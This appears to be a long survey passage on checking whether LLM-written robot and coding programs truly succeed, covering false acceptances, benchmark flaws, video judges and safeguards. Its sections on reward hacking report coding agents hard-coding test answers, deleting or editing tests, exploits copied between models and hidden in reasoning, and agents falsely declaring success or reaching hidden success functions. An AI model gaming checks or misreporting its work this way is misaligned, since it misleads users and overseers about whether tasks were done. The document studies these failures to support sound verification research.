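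For a task that repeats often but sometimes brings surprises, the best choice is probably a program that can return control to the agent when it needs help. RAX's programs do this by stopping with an error called Unsure. This works only if the program detects the problem. While the robot was learning to wipe up soy sauce, its program once reported that the table was clean although thin streaks remained, and a person had to ask the robot to wipe again.

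## How a program can pass its check and miss the goal

The robot that reported a clean table had run its program to the end and passed its own check, but streaks of soy sauce remained. A *false acceptance* occurs when a check passes a program that did not achieve the intended goal. This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the check. For example, a benchmark's designer may leave something out of the success condition, or a model judging a video may fail to detect that a plug stopped two millimetres short.

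### Four meanings of "it works"

Suppose someone asks a robot to open a drawer and a model writes the program. "It works" could mean any of these:

1. The program parses, so a computer can read it as valid code.
2. It runs to the end without an error.
3. It satisfies the written success condition, for instance that the drawer has moved more than 140 mm.
4. It does what the person wanted, which might be to get a spoon out.

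The third and fourth claims can each be true without the other. A drawer that is 136 mm open fails the condition but may be open enough for the spoon. Another drawer may meet the condition at 150 mm even though the robot knocked over a glass beside it.

Robot programs often run without an error and still miss the goal condition. In a study of feedback for robot programs, Chen and colleagues sorted the final programs' failures by how they appeared. Of these failures, 36% produced an error message, 18% ran out of steps, broke the simulation or ended with the program itself reporting failure, and 47% finished normally but missed the goal condition (the total is 101% because of rounding). Any checks inside the programs in that last group had detected no problem.

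The claims look slightly different for a PDDL task file. Since any valid plan satisfies the goal written in the file, what remains open is whether the file describes the right task. Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning*, measured these gaps with ViLaIn, a system in which GPT-4 and two vision models turn a photograph and an instruction into a task file. They generated 100 files in each of three domains:

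| Domain | Well formed | Has a valid plan | Contains every required object and fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (slicing vegetables for a salad) | 99% | 99% | 71% |
| Blocksworld | 99% | 94% | 36% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 100% | 58% | 12% |

The last column measures correctness only roughly. A file with extra false facts can still count as correct, and a file that describes the right task in a different but equivalent way counts as wrong.

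When planning failed, ViLaIn sent the planner's error message back to GPT-4, up to twice. In the cooking domain, this raised the share of files with a valid plan from 18% to 99%, and the share with every required fact from 9% to 71%. But a planner returns no error message for a file that describes the wrong task if that task is solvable. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When GPT-4 wrote each Blocksworld file in one piece instead of in parts, more files had a valid plan (99%, up from 94%), but far fewer contained every required fact (13%, down from 36%).

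*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known measurement of this gap. Of the task files that GPT-4o wrote from descriptions in ordinary language, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% were solvable and 24.8% were correct. *Planetarium* counts a file as correct if its objects can be renamed one-to-one so that its starting state and set of goal states match those of a reference file. Before comparing the files, it adds any facts that the goal implies, so a file may state or omit them. With exactly three blocks, for example, "a is on b and b is on c" implies that c is on the table and nothing is on a.

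The 24.8% figure probably understates how well GPT-4o understood requests. Many of the errors came from giving objects types, such as "block" or "room", in domains that don't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

Newer models write correct files for nearly all problems in these domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran about 60 *Planetarium* problems per test and allowed up to two repairs. GPT-5.5's files were equivalent to the reference 93% of the time, or 98% when the prompt included an example from the same domain. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% with and without the example. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached 27% without the example and 42% with it.

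The results are harder to interpret for problems with durations, quantities and something to minimise, such as fuel. GPT-5.5's files for these problems passed every automatic check at least 96% of the time but matched the reference at most 13% of the time. Rosa and colleagues had only a strict test for these domains, which requires the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to minimise as the reference, apart from names. A reasonable description can fail it. In another group of domains with the same test, a single example raised GPT-5.5's matches from 67% to 98%, so much of the gap in that group came from unfamiliar conventions rather than misunderstood requests. With durations and quantities, an example raised matches only from 7% to 13%.

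Some of those mismatches could still be real mistakes. In one of the problems given to GPT-4.1-mini, a rover had to collect a soil sample and recharge as rarely as possible. The model's file included the goal of collecting the sample but left out the instruction about recharging. The file parsed, the planner found a plan, VAL accepted the plan and a judging model approved the file, even though nothing in it discouraged unnecessary recharging.

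### Conditions in a simulator

Most robot benchmarks decide success with a condition on the simulator's exact state. Such a condition measures precisely, but it may measure something other than what the instruction asks for. Chu and colleagues went through 413 failed episodes of their agent OpenRUA and gave each one a main cause, using the agent's transcripts, its files and the benchmark's conditions:

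| Cause | LIBERO-PRO | CaP-Bench | RoboCasa365 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction didn't state the criterion | 42 | 1 | 36 | 79 |
| The condition contradicted the instruction | 17 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| The agent ran out of budget on undocumented behaviour of the machine | 15 | 0 | 125 | 140 |
| An object or force was beyond the robot's limits | 12 | 0 | 63 | 75 |
| The agent made a mistake | 18 | 6 | 76 | 100 |

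The first two rows add up to 98 episodes, or 24% of the failures. These include 14 episodes with the 140 mm drawer, in which the agent pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped because the instruction didn't mention a distance. A person might well accept 136 mm, though probably not 62 mm.

The problem is concentrated in LIBERO-PRO, where the first two rows cover 59 of 104 failures. Counting all 59 as successes would raise OpenRUA's score there from 87.0% to 94.4%, but this is an upper limit because some of those drawers were barely open. On RoboCasa365, the same two causes explain only about one failure in eight, so most of the low score there reflects real difficulty.

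An audit of failed episodes can't find episodes that the check wrongly passed. For example, a condition that checks whether a cup is within 5 cm of the middle of a shelf will also accept a cup lying on its side. Finding such cases requires watching a sample of the successes too, which matters most when a system scores 99%, as OpenRUA did on CaP-Bench.

Mistakes in a benchmark can also affect some systems more than others, as LIBERO-PRO's incorrect instructions did with trained policies.

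Stating the threshold in the instruction would have prevented the drawer problem. A more general remedy is to write the condition first and derive the instruction from it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) does this for planning. Each task begins as a PDDL description, GPT-5 turns it into ordinary language, and the researchers check the text against the PDDL. One resulting instruction requires a server's load to be "strictly less than its capacity" before the server can take more work. The systems under test receive only the text, and their plans are checked against the hidden PDDL. This works better for benchmarks than for everyday use, where a person starts with a wish and has no formal description yet.

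### Checks from the program's own author

Outside a benchmark, a task usually has no ready-made success condition. Li and colleagues note that when a model writes the check, it is often the same model that wrote the program. Such a check can catch slips, such as a missed grasp, but is unlikely to catch a misunderstanding of the task. If a model takes "open the drawer" to mean "open it a little", it may write a program that pulls the drawer 50 mm and a test that passes at 40 mm.

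Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, ten because of slips and ten because the author misunderstood the request. A check written by the same author catches nine of the slips and none of the misunderstandings. It accepts 80 good programs and 11 bad ones, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. A check written by someone who reads the request independently might catch nine of each. It would then accept only two bad programs, or 2.4% of those it accepts. This is the reason to have another person or model write the success condition, preferably before seeing the program.

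An agent that judges from the scene whether it has finished can also be wrong. *ICLWorld* (2026) includes robot tasks in which an agent must follow a demonstrated rule, such as the order of colours in which to load blocks into a box. GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed runs, Qwen3.8-Max in 26% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 45%. In their other failed runs, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max nearly always gave up, which at least gives the user a correct report. If an agent succeeded half the time and declared success in 45% of its failed runs, almost a third of its declarations of success would be wrong.

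These agents mostly understood the rule but misjudged what the cameras showed, so another author wouldn't necessarily have done better with the same images. Better evidence can help in such cases. In *Fly-by-Code*, agents falsely declared success far less often once they could write diagnostic programs.

Asking the model to review its own work separately is another common approach. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write each task file and then, with a different prompt, compare the file with the request. They inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand:

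| Verdict | File was faithful to the request | File was not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The reviewer was right in 13 of 24 cases, little better than chance. Its rejections were less reliable than its acceptances, since two thirds of the files it rejected were fine. It rejected one of these because a crate was both "clear" and "on" another crate, which it called a contradiction, but in that domain "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate. The sample is small, and Rosa and colleagues chose it to cover different kinds of case, so it doesn't give reliable error rates. In the GPT-5.5 runs on *Planetarium* problems without an example, all 59 files eventually passed review, including four that were not equivalent to the reference.

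### Models that judge a video

For real robots, researchers increasingly show a recording to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, most of them from real robots. They scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

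balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) / 2

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. These are some of the results, with the collections that were hardest and easiest on average among those containing both outcomes:

| Judge | All collections | Hardest (assembling small parts) | Easiest (staged mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
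| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Guardian, trained to detect robot failures | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B, trained to detect robot failures | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully seated. Contact is also difficult for robot programs, so the judges were unreliable on tasks where the programs are more likely to fail. A majority vote of the three best judges reached only 0.55 on the assembly tasks.

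Navasardyan and colleagues also informally read some of Gemma's reasoning behind its wrong answers and found that it tended to accept an attempt unless something proved that the attempt had failed. In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. In another, grapes looked as if they were in the gripper from one camera, and Gemma answered "success" even though two other cameras showed them on the table. Longer reasoning didn't prevent these errors, as Gemma's wrong answers came with more reasoning on average than its right ones. Two of the specialised judges had the opposite bias and answered "failure" to almost everything.

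A judge's verdict can also depend on how much of the video it is given. When a model first cropped the video to the relevant region, Gemini's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.773 to 0.797, but almost 18% of all verdicts changed, even though the attempts were the same. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong.

Judges can look much better than they are in the papers that introduce them, partly because many test sets contain mostly failures. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy on real robots was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as high. On a balanced sample from the same source, it recognised all 30 failures but accepted only 2 of the 30 successes.

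Another reason is that a judge can be accurate in the setting its developers trained it for and less accurate elsewhere. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports 90% accuracy at telling whether a simulated robot did the instructed task or a different one. *FailBench* scored the I-FailSense model at 0.50 on its much broader collection. Guardian shows the same pattern within *FailBench*, where it scored 0.74 and 0.85 on two collections from its own developers but averaged 0.60 on the other eleven, below the 0.64 of the general model they built it from. A specialised judge can therefore be a sensible choice for one robot doing one kind of task, as long as someone tests it again when the task changes.

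More specific questions also help. In *AgentRoboCritic*, GPT-6 Astra agreed closely with human labels when it judged only whether each movement had achieved its stated aim. Without that aim, it became much worse at identifying what had gone wrong. Du and colleagues also trained an open model for the same job, raising its accuracy at naming the type of failure from 33% to 74%. A judge that recognises every missed grasp could still fail to notice that the finished task is not what the person wanted. GPT-6 Astra is also much newer than the models in *FailBench*, which included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so 0.77 is probably too low for the best current judges.

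### What each kind of error costs

A check can also reject a program that achieved the goal, which is a *false rejection*. Let t be the share of successes that a check accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts. From the definition of balanced accuracy,

t − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

which is 0.54 for a judge that scores 0.77. For example, a judge that leans towards acceptance could have t = 0.90 and f = 0.36.

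In a single run, a false acceptance ends the work too early, and the user may find the cup still on the floor. A false rejection makes the agent try again, which can undo a success. In one set of Rosa and colleagues' tests, 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts matched the reference, but only 57% did after the repair loop, because the checks had rejected good files and the model had then changed them.

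A false acceptance does more harm when the system saves the program as a skill, because later programs may call it. The share of saved skills that are bad depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the example judge evaluates 1,000 attempts at a hard task, of which 100 succeed. It accepts 90 of the successes and 0.36 × 900 = 324 of the failures, so 78% of the saved skills are bad. If 900 attempts succeed, it accepts 810 successes and 36 failures, so only 4% of the saved skills are bad. The same judge can therefore be adequate for easy tasks but useless for hard ones. A false rejection does less harm here, because the agent only has to write the skill again.

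Requiring a second success on a new case helps, but less than one might expect. If the judge's errors on the two cases are independent, and a bad skill fails both times, then f falls to 0.36² ≈ 0.13 and t to 0.81. On the hard task, 59% of the saved skills would still be bad. But the errors are often not independent. A judge that can't detect whether a plug is fully in its socket will probably make the same mistake in the next video. New cases are better for catching programs that work only in the layout where the agent wrote them.

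In a published score, the two errors partly cancel, but they also make different systems look more alike. If the true success rate is s, the check reports

m = s × t + (1 − s) × f = f + (t − f) × s

With the example judge, a system that succeeds 50% of the time scores 63% and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 74%, so a real difference of 20 points shrinks to about 11. Any judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 shrinks differences to 54% of their true size, whether it mostly passes failures or mostly rejects successes. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 shrinks them to 20%. This assumes that t and f are the same for both systems. If one system's failures look more convincing on video, the worse system could score higher.

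Researchers who know a check's error rates can correct the score by solving for s:

s = (m − f) / (t − f)

For the first system, this gives (0.63 − 0.36) / 0.54 = 50%. The judge's error rates have to be measured on attempts that people have labelled. With 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the corrected score would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, however many runs the judge had scored. Having 500 of each would reduce this to about 5 points. Human labels contain mistakes too. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of *FailBench* by hand and replaced any samples whose original labels looked wrong or ambiguous. The labelled attempts also have to resemble the ones being scored, because error rates measured on videos of a robot moving blocks would be badly wrong for a robot that plugs in cables.

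## What happens when programs are selected for passing

When a program fails its check, most agents write another, and the user gets the first one that passes. This process can deliver many wrong programs even when the check looks fairly reliable.

Suppose one in five of an agent's programs is right, and the check accepts 95% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

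- right and accepted: 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%
- wrong and accepted: 0.8 × 0.10 = 8%
- rejected: the remaining 73%

With a single attempt, the agent delivers a wrong program 8% of the time. If it keeps writing new programs until one passes the same check, the rate rises to 0.08 / 0.27 ≈ 30%.

| Attempts allowed | Right program delivered | Wrong program delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
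| 5 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 67% | 28% | 4% |
| Until one passes | 70% | 30% | 0% |

On a harder task, where only one program in twenty is right, 4.75% of attempts produce a right program that passes and 9.5% produce a wrong program that passes. An agent that retries until a program passes therefore delivers a wrong one 0.095 / 0.1425 ≈ 67% of the time.

Retrying also gives the user more correct programs, so it is worthwhile if a wrong program does little harm. It doesn't make a pass less trustworthy, since 8 of every 27 passes are wrong even on the first attempt. But wrong programs that pass now replace some failures the user would have noticed.

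Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes a late pass weaker evidence of a correct program than an early one. Suppose half of the tasks are like the first example and the agent can't solve the other half at all. A program that passes on the first attempt is right 51% of the time, and one that passes on the tenth attempt only 20%. Limiting retries is therefore an easy safeguard, and it helps to know how many attempts came before a pass.

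Reducing false acceptances helps much more than reducing false rejections. If the check accepted 1% of wrong programs instead of 10%, the share of delivered programs that are wrong would fall from 30% to 4% on the easier task and from 67% to 17% on the harder one. Accepting every right program instead of 95% would only lower the share on the easier task from 30% to 29%.

### Three mechanisms

The agent in these examples has no information about the check and tries to complete the task. False acceptances can also increase because training changes the model, or because the model has access to the check and writes code to satisfy it. In the table, a *blind spot* is a kind of failure that the check regularly accepts.

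| Mechanism | What changes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among honest attempts | Which program the user gets | An independent check finds that single attempts are wrong as often as before |
| Training on the check's verdicts | The model, whose first attempts now fall into blind spots more often | The same training with correct verdicts doesn't have this effect |
| Writing code to satisfy a visible check | The program, although the model is the same | The same model stops writing such programs when the check is hidden |

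The mechanisms can occur together. *Reward hacking*, the usual term for scoring well without doing the intended task, often refers both to what happens in training and to writing code to pass a visible check.

A pass alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and it is even weaker evidence of what the model was trying to do. Suspicious behaviour can also have a harmless cause. In *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for simulated robots, a monitor flagged 194 of 1,890 runs because the agent's session log had disappeared or changed. In 90 of these runs, the agent had deleted the log while tidying its output folder.

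### Training on a judge's verdicts

The clearest robot evidence for the training mechanism comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, though they trained a neural policy rather than a program. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three and trained its policy with Robometer, a model that scores a robot's attempt from eight video frames. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers trained the same policy with the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

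Both rates rose because of what the robot did the rest of the time. Most failures achieved very little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores better than the alternatives. Roughly, if p is how often an outcome occurred before training and r is its score,

new frequency ∝ p × exp(r / β)

where β controls how far training can move the policy. As a simplified example, suppose this factor is twice as large for successes and wrong-drawer failures as for other failures. The three frequencies start at 17.2%, 14.1% and 68.7%. Doubling the first two and rescaling so that they add up to 100% gives 26.2%, 21.5% and 52.3%. Training has then raised success by 9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.

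Two ordinary precautions, checking the success rate and checking Robometer's overall accuracy, would not have revealed the problem. The success rate went up, and Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. But for wrong-drawer failures, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a cube of a certain colour, with a decoy cube nearby. Before training the policy, Luo and colleagues used the same explanation to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

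The researchers then redrew each video, putting every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer added nothing to the score. Training on these corrected scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. This method doesn't need labelled examples, but it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures were 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with the original scores and 10.8% after training with the corrected ones.

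Li and colleagues write that nobody has systematically measured whether a search over programs would exploit a judge to the same degree.

### Failures that become harder to see

A judge can also miss a larger share of failures when nothing has been trained on its verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a scripted controller that places a cube in a tray in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. They repeatedly adjusted its settings, such as the height it releases the cube from, to match attempts the simulator had confirmed as successes. A vision-language model judged images of the results, but its verdicts didn't influence the adjustments.

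Success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some of the remaining failures, the gripper was still holding the cube above the floor of the tray. The judge accepted 31.1% of such failures before the adjustments and 50.0% afterwards. More of the cubes now hung below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap underneath from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 cubes hanging below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

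The judge played no part in the controller's training, so the rise from 31.1% to 50.0% can't be the result of the controller learning to fool it. Selecting successes explains only part of the rise, since about half of it also appeared when the researchers fitted the settings to every attempt, including failures.

The adjusted controller is better for a user. Failures of this kind that the judge accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But the judge's old error rate no longer applies, so anyone who uses that rate to correct a score has to measure it again as the programs improve.

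### Learning from the scoring code

Agents that practise on a benchmark can often read the code that decides success. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines what they learn from it. In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot by writing code for tasks from RoboDojo. After each round of practice, Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and notes for Astra. In one version, Opus saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it also read the scoring code and saw a detailed score.

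In 16 of the 25 tasks, the scoring code disagreed with the instruction, usually by requiring more. In one button-pressing task, the code required exactly two presses of the blue button between two groups of red presses, which the instruction didn't mention. The researchers wrote new criteria for these 16 tasks that followed the instructions, and judged the same test runs by both versions. They also tried the libraries on ten new tasks, using the benchmark's original criteria.

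| Opus saw | 9 tasks with matching criteria | 16 other tasks, original criteria | Same runs, rewritten criteria | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 83.3% | 27.8% | 47.2% | 40.0% |
| Scoring code as well | 80.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

Reading the code helped only where the code and the instruction disagreed, and the advantage disappeared under the rewritten criteria. On the button task, the library from the version that read the code succeeded in all 20 test layouts under the original criteria and in none under the rewritten ones. The advantage also didn't carry over to new tasks, 32.5% of which the agent solved with no library.

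The reverse also happened when Opus read the rewritten criteria during practice on ten of the tasks. The resulting library scored 65.0% under those criteria and 13.5% under the original ones. For example, the agent no longer set a bottle upright after pouring, because only the original code required it.

None of this is cheating. If an unstated rule in the scoring code is what somebody wants, an agent that reads the code is learning the task. But a robot in a kitchen has no scoring code to read, so gains that depend on reading it are weak evidence of how the robot would do there. The exact numbers are uncertain because each task had only 20 test layouts and the researchers wrote the new criteria themselves.

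Some agents go further and use information or methods the researchers didn't intend. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the exact positions of objects and a success function it could call without limit. The prompt told the model not to cheat. The model passed all 50 tasks of the MetaWorld benchmark, but the researchers counted two of the solutions as failures because one read the simulator's internal state and the other searched exhaustively through final positions. The exhaustive search is an extreme form of selection, and its result probably works only for the layout in which the agent found it.

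### A bad check saved as a fact

An agent that has no way to check its programs may build one, and selecting programs with that check then multiplies the check's mistakes. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let coding agents practise on simulated robot tasks without instructions or a judge. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to decide whether an object was in the right place and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Three of these were failures, and nothing moved in any of them, so the program had no example of an object that moved and ended up in the wrong place.

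The program then reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 637 of them (91%). The agent stopped as soon as the program reported success, so those 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the program's result in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Such runs vary a lot, so the bad check may not explain the whole difference.

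The agent trusted a check that was too easy to pass, and it had no other information that could have shown the mistake. It doesn't seem to have exploited anything.

### Coding agents and their tests

In ordinary programming, the check is usually a set of tests, and a coding agent can often read and edit them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark around this situation from 154 difficult programming problems. The agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a template for the solution, most of the tests and the script that runs them. The researchers keep up to ten tests per problem hidden. These are the results on the 145 problems with clear requirements:

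| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers to particular tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the tests | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

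The shortcuts are hard to classify. A program that handles small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones may be an attempt to pass the tests, or it may be the best the model could do. The deletions were less serious than they look, because Gemini's solutions were correct whenever it deleted the test script. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up test files after finishing.

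On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers to particular tests in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Bad tests apparently encourage this behaviour, although nine problems is a very small sample.

These three models date from 2025. The researchers also ran newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler, shared set-up and found no clear overall trend over time. Rates fell across successive Anthropic reasoning models, but newer models solve more of the problems honestly and may still take shortcuts on harder ones.

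*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, makes a pass easier to interpret by changing the tests so that they contradict the instructions. Any program that passes must therefore violate the instructions. A pass still doesn't establish the model's intent, since a model might reasonably treat the tests as the better guide to what the user wants.

#### Copying another agent's exploit

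Agents can also pick up exploits from each other's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small open models on programming problems with a flawed test system that a submission could interfere with. The models had already read documents about how such test systems work. A stricter checker, which compared only the outputs, showed that the share of submissions that passed the flawed system rose well above the share that solved the problem. The researchers counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained a known method of interference, passed the flawed system and failed the strict one.

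They then showed other models ten passing submissions from a trained model, all for different problems, and asked them to write their own. Some of the trained model's submissions came with an extra file that changed how the system reported results. These are the shares of new submissions that were exploits:

| Model that saw the examples | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% |
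| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

Examples from a different trained model, which ended the test run early, had less influence, leading to exploits in 18.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra file looked like ordinary test equipment, while the early exit had no obvious connection to the task. Some models may therefore have copied the file as a normal part of a solution, so the table measures how readily models adopt such code, not why they do. Ability isn't the deciding factor, since GPT-5.5 is a strong model and almost never did so.

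In some chains where each model learned only from the previous one's passing submissions, the exploits persisted on hard problems after the trained model was no longer in the chain. Across the full set of problems, genuine solutions generally diluted them.

### Which safeguards work

Hiding some of the tests is a good way to catch programs that store answers. In *EvilGenie*, no such program passed both the visible and hidden tests on the clearly defined problems. Three of Claude Code's other shortcuts passed every test, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. A few legitimate programs failed a single hidden test, for instance because they were too slow.

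Hidden tests also require more careful task descriptions. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent that could not see the tests used to grade it. In one task, the description left out whether an interval included its endpoints, and the agent never succeeded. When the description specified this, the agent passed the same tests half the time.

A language model that reads the code can catch shortcuts that tests miss. Several judges in *EvilGenie* made at most one mistake on the clearly defined problems, so code seems much easier to judge than robot video. But people reviewed mainly the programs that some automatic method had flagged, so shortcuts that every method missed would hardly show up. In Hu and colleagues' study, a review by the coding model itself or by a separate model reduced the number of exploits delivered, though the separate reviewers also rejected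 some genuine solutions. Reading the model's written reasoning is less reliable, because two of the four trained models almost always left the exploit out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate.

#### Keeping the check out of reach

An agent can't copy reference solutions or edit a checking program if they are stored outside the environment it can access. In *RoboARC*, about 27 runs searched the agent's environment for reference solutions and found none, because the researchers had stored them elsewhere. *The Embodied First Exam* also keeps its checking program outside the agent's environment.

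Such barriers often have gaps. Wang and colleagues graded programs in a separate environment and ignored any success the program itself reported. Agents still found object shapes in the simulator's files, which was allowed but isn't possible on a real robot. Claude Opus 5 read such files in 1,533 of 1,743 runs on one set of tasks. In a pilot, the researchers tried to hide the simulator's success function, but two models found another way to call it within a single session. The main work in isolating programs is therefore trying to break the barriers.

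#### A judge that the author can't adjust

Freezing the judge before anyone writes the program prevents the program's author from weakening the judge later. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that produces training data for robots. One agent writes and freezes the judge. Another writes the control program and gets verdicts on practice layouts, but can't read the judge or run the layouts reserved for the final test. A separate agent then reviews every video the system produces.

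On five real-robot tasks, policies trained on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on recordings of people controlling the robot. Setting up a task cost $21 on average, plus $5 to prepare the video generation, and each accepted recording cost $0.80, including the review. The results support the system as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a judge that the author could read or change, so the results don't show how much freezing the judge helps. Freezing also can't correct a judge that was wrong about the task from the start.

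#### New starting positions

Starting positions that the agent didn't choose have a clearer effect. In *SEAR*'s experiments on a real robot, agents reset the scene themselves and normally stopped practising after ten successes in a row. Six programs reached this target, but only one succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had set up, and two succeeded in only four. Opus had created few difficult positions when practising with a T-shaped object. Only 10 of its 64 practice starts required turning the object by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. Testing this way takes modest effort, since a person arranges ten scenes per task and a program typically runs for about four minutes in each.

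The final test also has to be used only once on each delivered program. If the agent can revise its program after failing and take the same test again, the test becomes one more check to retry against. Used once, a second check with the same error rates as the first would cut the share of wrong deliveries in the first example from 30% to about 4%, provided it wasn't prone to missing the same errors.

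#### People looking at a sample

Human review needs no access to the model or the check, and a small sample is enough to find a large problem. If 30% of accepted programs are wrong, ten randomly chosen ones will include at least one wrong program 97% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The sample should include programs that looked fine. Tsui and colleagues didn't check those, so they don't know how many improper solutions their automatic reviewer missed. In the *SEAR* run, 91% of the declared successes were wrong, so a person who watched three of those successes, chosen at random, would almost certainly have found the problem.

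## Proving that a program reaches its goal

A proof that a program reaches its goal covers every task that meets the proof's stated conditions, including tasks far too large to run, while tests and reviews cover only the tasks that somebody runs or looks at.

The Spanner loop, in which the worker picks up every usable spanner on his way to the gate, has a short proof. The proof assumes that the path is a single line, that all the spanners are usable and lie along it, and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts.

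1. The worker stops at every place on the path and picks up every spanner there, so he reaches the gate with all of them.
2. He therefore arrives with at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts.
3. Each tightening uses up one spanner and removes one loose nut, so he still has enough spanners for the remaining nuts.

The length of the path and the number of nuts don't matter. Step 1 is false for the faulty version of the loop, which picks up at most one spanner at each place, so the proof fails. Six small random tests would miss the same mistake about half the time.

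People also make mistakes in proofs, especially long ones, so researchers have computers check them. Lean is a programming language that can also express theorems and their proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a finished proof. The check is equally reliable whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, because it depends only on the kernel and a few standard *axioms* (statements that Lean assumes without proof).

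### A solver that works on every valid task

Stein and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write general solvers in Lean and then prove that they work. A person supplies the PDDL domain and a list of conditions describing the tasks the solver has to handle. The rest is automatic:

1. An ordinary program translates the domain into Lean. It numbers the objects and turns each kind of fact into a function that returns true or false, so link(5, 6) is true if a link leads from object 5 to object 6. Each action becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects.
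2. The model writes the solver, starting from a strategy that the researchers took from their earlier study and corrected where necessary.
3. A computer runs the solver on six small tasks, and VAL checks the plans. The model repairs the solver if one fails.
4. The model writes a proof that the solver works on every valid task. If Lean reports an error, the model tries again.

In words, the theorem is that for every starting state and goal that meet the conditions, each action in the solver's plan is possible when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end. In symbols, with s for the starting state, g for the goal and π = solve(s, g) for the plan,

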